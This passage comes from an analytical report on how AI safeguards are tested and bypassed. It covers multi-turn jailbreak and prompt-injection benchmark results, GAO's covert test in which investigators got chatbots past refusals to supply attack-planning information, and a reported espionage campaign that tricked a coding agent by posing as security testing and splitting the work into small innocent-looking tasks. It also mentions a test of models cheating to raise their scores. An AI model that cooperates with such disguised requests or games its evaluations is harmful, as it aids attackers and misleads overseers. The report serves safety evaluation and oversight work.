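| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
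| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Single-prompt results alone would mislead a buyer. GPT-5.4 was about as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but attackers succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 in conversations. Nova 2 Lite did poorly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations of all 15 models.

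The study doesn't establish that Amazon's models become safer the longer an attacker talks to them, which would be surprising. Conley and Chang did not use the same requests for single prompts and conversations. The weakest areas for single prompts included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while those for conversations included murder, attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, and branded content. Amazon's models may just do badly on the kind of material in the first set. Cisco's staff also chose prompts partly because they had worked well before, and a prompt that works well on one company's models may work less well on another's.

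Turning on Grok's reasoning, which makes it work through a problem before answering, lowered the attacks' success rate in conversations by about 45 percentage points. This comparison is cleaner because the model and the attacks were the same. Conley and Chang argue that companies should disclose such effects. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes the weaker setting as the default, so a business could be using it without having chosen it. FAR.AI still found hundreds of jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 with a high level of reasoning.

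Cisco's percentages are less precise than they look. Each conversation contains about five attacks, which are unlikely to be independent of each other, so the published margins of error are probably too narrow. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them. They also say their results measure the bare models, not products with content filters. That can't be entirely right for models behind an API, because some vendors run filters on their own servers that customers can't remove.

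Cisco sells AI security, so it benefits if buyers worry about the models they use. Its study recommends that buyers commission independent tests with conversations. That commercial interest is a reason to be careful with words such as "collapse" in the study's title, but it gives Cisco no obvious motive to rank Google below Anthropic. FAR.AI, which used different attacks, newer models and a different judge, also placed Grok and Gemini well below Claude.

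### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 tests of AI models. According to the news site iAfrica, one measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model processes for someone else.

In prompt injection, unlike misuse, the user is the victim, and the safeguard has to stop the model from following a third party's instructions. A filter that screens users' questions about weapons may not stop a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails, because the same request is ordinary when the user makes it.

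The rankings therefore differ. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. At the other end, they succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a success rate of 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Argon is newer than the Gemini model that FAR.AI tested, so Google may have improved its defences generally. But this test did not measure whether Argon would help a user who wants a chemical weapon.

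These rates are for up to 15 attacks, and the rates for a single attack would be much lower. If the attacks were independent, a success rate of 94.3% within 15 attacks would mean about 17% per attack, and 2.3% would mean about 0.16%.

Gray Swan also tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and iAfrica reports that they weaken under sustained pressure. The press accounts give no figures, so this result adds little to what the expert red-teamers had already found. Another test measures how often a model cheats on a task to get a better score, which is a fault in the model rather than misuse by a user. Twelve of the tests come from a partnership with Nvidia. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia ranked last on prompt injection, which suggests that the partnership did not skew the results in its favor.

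Some indexes combine prompt injections and jailbreaks into one score. The security company F5 does this with common attacks of both kinds, as its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* explains. A single score is convenient, but it doesn't separate the injection results needed by a company choosing a model to read its customers' emails from the jailbreak results needed by a regulator worried about weapons.

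### Why the rankings differ

Much of the difference between tests comes from the attacks they use. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), an academic comparison, found that eight models answered between 0% and about 4% of harmful requests when asked directly, so a ranking without attacks would have been mostly noise. With jailbreaks, the models' results differed widely, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale failed 45% of the time. Attacks fixed in advance, such as FAR.AI's, favour companies that have trained their filters on well-known techniques. Cisco's conversations test whether the safeguards hold when the attacker changes approach, though the requests are often much less dangerous.

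The choice of requests matters at least as much. Companies use their strongest filters for weapons and cyberattacks and may have none for profanity. A company could therefore do very well in FAR.AI's tests and poorly in Cisco's.

The same answers can also produce seemingly opposite results under different definitions of success. Suppose every jailbreak in a test works on 60% of requests. Cisco would report an attack success rate of 60%, while FAR.AI would report no universal jailbreaks, because none reaches 75%. FAR.AI's zeros for OpenAI's models are compatible with Cisco's 25% for GPT-5.4, since some harmful answers may get through even when no single jailbreak is reliable.

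There is no accepted standard for deciding which test design is right. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or how they compare across models. Results deserve more trust when tests with different designs agree, and Grok's weakness is the best example. F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* describes Grok 4.5 as much stronger in ability than in security, and says the same of three of the four open-weight models among the ten most capable it ranked. A criminal refused by Claude could also turn to those open-weight models.

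Results also go out of date quickly. SecureBio found that models' scores on its biology test changed from one day to the next, and takes this as evidence that companies keep adjusting their safeguards without releasing a new model. A company can tighten its filters after a bad result, or loosen them after customers complain, without changing the model's name.

FAR.AI and Cisco both tested models through the API, but a consumer app may have extra filters or different settings. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, most of them open or implicit requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Neither team reports whether any company questioned, restricted or closed the accounts used for testing.

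## Covert tests and records of real misuse

A red team usually works with the developer's knowledge, so the developer can exempt its accounts from bans. In a covert test, the developer treats the testers as ordinary customers, so the test covers the whole service, including whether anyone at the company notices what an account is doing. Records of real misuse also cover users who mean harm, but outsiders see only the cases that somebody discovered and published.

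### The GAO's test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, ran a covert test in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO used survey and web-traffic data to pick four widely used American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. One scenario was an explosive attack meant to kill many people, and the other was an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each. According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026), the investigators posed as ordinary users, and the developers did not know about the test.

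GAO's report, GAO-27-108814, is dated 16 October 2026, and GAO released it on 18 November. Its public summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes much the same sequence on every platform. The investigators' requests triggered the safeguards, the investigators got around them with common techniques, and the platform then supplied information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. This took less than 12 hours on each platform.

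The agency checked this information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and called the plans largely viable. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that the explosives would work. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions errors in other details: inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event. For safety reasons, GAO did not test every instruction. It judged whether the information could help someone plan an attack, which is a less demanding standard than whether the attack would succeed.

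GAO's choice of subjects affects how widely its result applies. When FAR.AI tested the same four companies in July, the APIs of three of them blocked almost none of its technical requests about explosives but at least 81% of those about biology. GAO may therefore have tested subjects that the companies filter lightly, and its success is only weak evidence about the filters on biological weapons, which have taken expert teams hours to defeat.

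### The companies' objections

All four companies sent GAO written replies. MeriTalk and IBTimes UK report the main objections and the agency's answers.

| Objection | Raised by | GAO's answer |
|---|---|---|
| There were too few trials, and the results can't rank the platforms | Anthropic | Agreed |
| There was no comparison with an ordinary web search | Anthropic | Such a comparison would be useful but was outside the scope |
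| It is unclear which details came from the chatbot | OpenAI | The report describes its methods, and ChatGPT did eventually give usable information |
| The models were older ones | Google | The results apply to the versions available at the time |

Four successes in four attempts don't rule out that about half of such attempts fail. If every attempt succeeded with the same probability p, the chance of four successes in a row would be p^4, which is 5% when p is about 47%. GAO's main claim doesn't depend on the rate, because one success on a platform shows that someone who looks like an ordinary customer can get past its safeguards.

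A more serious gap is that GAO measured how long planning took with the chatbot but not how long it would have taken with a web search instead. Yet CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes GAO as saying that plans which "could have taken weeks or months" took hours. In the same passage, GAO conceded that the details were not novel and that many were available online, but added that the platforms could raise ideas that basic research would not readily turn up.

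That may well be true, but GAO estimated it and did not measure it. A researcher could test it by giving one group a chatbot and another only a search engine, then having experts grade both sets of plans without knowing which group wrote them. The result would depend on who took part. Professional investigators are good at research, so they might need a chatbot less than novices would, and they might also get past its refusals faster.

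OpenAI's complaint about where the details came from has some merit. According to MeriTalk, the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. The 12-hour limit applies to testing on each platform, so it may exclude time spent on other research. GAO says in one part of its summary that the platforms produced "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor" and in another that they generated the attack plans. The first, weaker claim fits the evidence better.

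Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). But it said it could not verify the findings. GAO had withheld its prompts and bypass methods, and did not say which platform produced which plan. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes Anthropic asking for more detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO had a good reason not to publish its prompts, but that reason doesn't apply to privately giving each company its own transcripts, as FAR.AI did with its unredacted report.

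### Three bad answers out of 325

One of the companies discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. According to Walsh in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to suggestions of something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, but pointed out that GAO still got what it wanted.

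Walsh didn't name the company, but it may have been OpenAI, which reviewed 325 responses. OpenAI found that three of ChatGPT's responses fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, a test that scored each response separately would have reported an attack success rate of about 0.9%, although the user ended up with information for an attack. OpenAI and GAO can both be right, because planning an attack involves a lot of ordinary logistics, and a chatbot can answer most questions about logistics without breaking any rule. Glukhov and colleagues had pointed out that a user can collect harmless pieces of information and combine them later, and GAO's investigators did some of that combining themselves.

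OpenAI also reran the requests behind the 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. It reported that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, and that Astra refused the requests behind the three bad responses. Nobody outside the company has verified this.

Even if the report is accurate, replaying the prompts is an easy test for Astra. GAO's investigators chose their words in response to ChatGPT's earlier answers, and would have tried something else if Astra had refused. In the follow-up experiment by Xin and colleagues, adapting an attack to the filter roughly tripled its success rate. A fair test would give new investigators another 12 hours to try to get past Astra's safeguards.

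Google's objection about older models applies to almost any audit that takes months to check and publish. GAO tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), and all four companies say they have improved their products since. The objection is stronger for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose newer models withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July, than for Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI), whose newer models did not. Newer models also don't always resist better. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's models after Astra were less resistant to jailbreaks, and that adjusting what they refuse only partly mitigated the problem.

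### Suspensions and deleted text

Account suspension is the safeguard meant to stop a persistent user, and the covert test gave the companies a fair chance to use it. IBTimes UK reports one suspension, which came after testing had ended. If a third of 300 prompts led to refusals, the user of that platform received about 100 refusals. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer would have suspended an account long before that.

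Two platforms removed parts of the investigators' chat histories. Scripps News reports that these were the two in the grid scenario, and that they removed information they had already provided. GAO could not tell whether the removals were a safety measure or an error. Removing an answer does little against a user who has already read or saved it, though it might still be useful if it also alerted staff to review the account.

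GAO could see only what a customer sees. A company may have flagged an account internally, or still been reviewing it when the test ended. If an attack takes weeks to prepare, suspending the account or calling the police a few days later might be soon enough. GAO could not tell from the test how often that would happen.

SpaceXAI gave GAO another explanation. It said that it moderates accounts according to their risk, and that the paid, US-based accounts the investigators used have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. This is a sensible way to use limited attention if most abuse comes from free accounts, but it lets a domestic attacker cheaply reduce scrutiny by buying a subscription. Payment does leave a record that the police can follow afterwards, which may deter attackers, though less so those who don't hope to escape.

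### Users who reveal their purpose

GAO's investigators disguised what they wanted, but researchers in another covert test left clues from which a chatbot could have worked out their purpose. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit watchdog, and the broadcaster CNN published that test in March 2026. Their researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks, according to GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the clues in the prompts included racist or antisemitic ideas.

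Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. The other two, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, refused more often than they helped, and only Claude consistently tried to dissuade the user.

AI CERTs, a training company, reports that the test used nine scenarios with two prompts each and collected 720 responses, and that Claude refused 68% of the time. Each chatbot gave 72 responses, so Claude failed to refuse about 23 times. With so few responses, the margin of error is at least 11 percentage points either way, and probably more because they all came from the same 18 prompts. That margin is still far too small to explain the gap between Claude and Meta AI.

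The percentages measure whether a chatbot responds to signs of intent, not how much danger it added, because a "helpful" response in this test could include advice on places or weapons that anyone can look up. Walsh said of the GAO test that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". That defence is fair when the user hides the motive, but it is poor here because the chatbots had clues and one of them acted on those clues most of the time. OpenAI told GAO that its rules require a model to refuse when the context suggests illegal intent, even if the same information would be acceptable in another context.

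### What developers have found in their own records

Developers also look for real misuse and publish some of what they find. GAO reported in October 2024 that developers said they might monitor their models for improper use. One developer collected information on users who broke its policies and barred them from further use.

Early reports described modest gains for attackers. *Generative AI makes Chinese, Iranian hackers more efficient, report says* (КУПУЙ!, 2025) summarises a study Google published in January 2025 of how government-backed hackers and propagandists had used its Gemini chatbot. Iranian groups were the heaviest users, and China and North Korea also featured prominently. Google found that the chatbot let attackers "move faster and at higher volume" but did not give them new kinds of attack. OpenAI and Microsoft had reached similar conclusions about their own services. Adam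 Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations agreed that AI sped up some tasks, such as writing deceptive emails, without fundamentally changing hacking. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security expected defenders to benefit about as much as attackers.

Working faster still helps attackers. A group that can write ten times as many convincing emails in a day will probably fool more people, even if each email is no better than before. GAO drew a similar conclusion from its own test, that existing information could be obtained faster.

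OpenAI's October 2025 report described users who split their work between different companies' models. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), state-linked groups typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the plans. One Russian group was producing material for a covert influence campaign. OpenAI banned several accounts tied to such campaigns.

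A ban by one company may do little to stop a group that already uses models from several. Each company also sees only the work done on its own model, and the planning may look harmless without the rest. Companies could compare records, but they would have to share information about customers, many of them innocent. If the group runs the other model on its own computers, as it can with an open-weight model, no second company has records to compare.

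The number of accounts closed is also a poor measure of what a ban achieves, because one person can open 50 accounts and a whole team can share one. The time banned users took to return would be a more useful figure, and Clymer and colleagues want developers to measure it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude's coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points in each operation.

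The attackers got the model to cooperate by falsely presenting the work as legitimate security testing and splitting it into small tasks that looked innocent. This exploited the dual-use problem and the weakness of judging each request separately. Refusal training did not stop them. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for about ten days, closing accounts as it identified them, warning affected organisations and informing the authorities.

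Monitoring therefore caught the campaign after refusals had failed to stop it, but too late for the organisations already breached. Clymer and colleagues left fast cyberattacks like this one as an open problem.

If the estimate of 80 to 90% refers to hours of labour, and the model's share took none of the attackers' time, they did only 10 to 20% of the work themselves and the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because the model sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, and somebody had to check them. A skilled team might have carried out the same break-ins by hand, only more slowly, so the model's large share of the work doesn't show that the attackers could do something new. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic holds the account records.

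In January 2025, Google found that AI had not changed what hackers do. That was accurate for the chatbots of the time, but it is no longer a reliable guide to models that can run software and work on a task for hours.

### Misuse that never reaches a report

Every case in a developer's report has passed two selections. The company had to detect the misuse and then had to choose to publish it. If M people misuse a service, the company detects a share d of them and publishes a share q of those it detects, the public learns of

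M × d × q

cases. Suppose a company publishes 20 cases. If it detects half of all misuse and publishes half of what it detects, there were 80 cases. If it detects 5% and publishes a fifth, there were 2,000. The published number is the same in both situations, so it can't distinguish them. For the same reason, a rise in account bans could mean more misuse or better detection.

Selection also distorts the picture of who misuses AI and what they gain. If 800 careless people and 200 careful people misuse a service, and the company catches 30% of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones, it catches 240 careless people and 4 careful ones. Careful people are then a fifth of all misusers but fewer than 2% of those caught. Anyone who read only the company's files would conclude that nearly all misusers are careless, and might also conclude that they gain little. Developers do catch some professionals,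 since Google's report included state hackers, but they may catch such groups mainly in their least careful operations.

Companies choose which cases of misuse to publish, and it is hard to say which way this biases the evidence. A company looks good when it catches a spy, and a dramatic case also advertises how capable its model is. It has less reason to publicise a case that it discovered only because a victim complained. Anthropic's espionage report only partly fits this pattern, because Anthropic admitted that some of the break-ins had succeeded. Some detected cases may not be misuse, since Anthropic could not be certain that the people in its biology cases meant harm.

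Outsiders discover some misuse without the developer's help. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* reports that the security firm Huntress traced an infected Mac to a ChatGPT conversation that criminals had made public and promoted in search results. The victim had installed data-stealing software by following advice in the conversation. Huntress then got both ChatGPT and Grok to produce similar advice. Someone who looked only at developers' reports might never have learned of the case.

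Such outside discoveries could help researchers estimate how much developers miss. Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. Suppose a developer has found 60 cases, outside investigators working from victims' computers have found 20 on the same service, and 4 cases are on both lists. The developer found 4 of the investigators' 20 cases, or a fifth. If it found a fifth of all the others too, the total is

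60 × 20 / 4 = 300.

The estimate is too low if the developer and the investigators tend to find the same clumsy cases, which seems likely. It also requires them to compare their lists. Misuse that leaves no victim's computer to examine, such as a plan nobody has carried out, would appear only on the developer's list.

A covert test avoids part of this problem because the investigators know how many attempts they made. GAO made four, and one led to a suspension. With so few attempts, the true suspension rate for users who behave as the investigators did could be anywhere from under 1% to about 81%. A hundred attempts with the same proportion of suspensions would narrow that range to roughly 17% to 35%.
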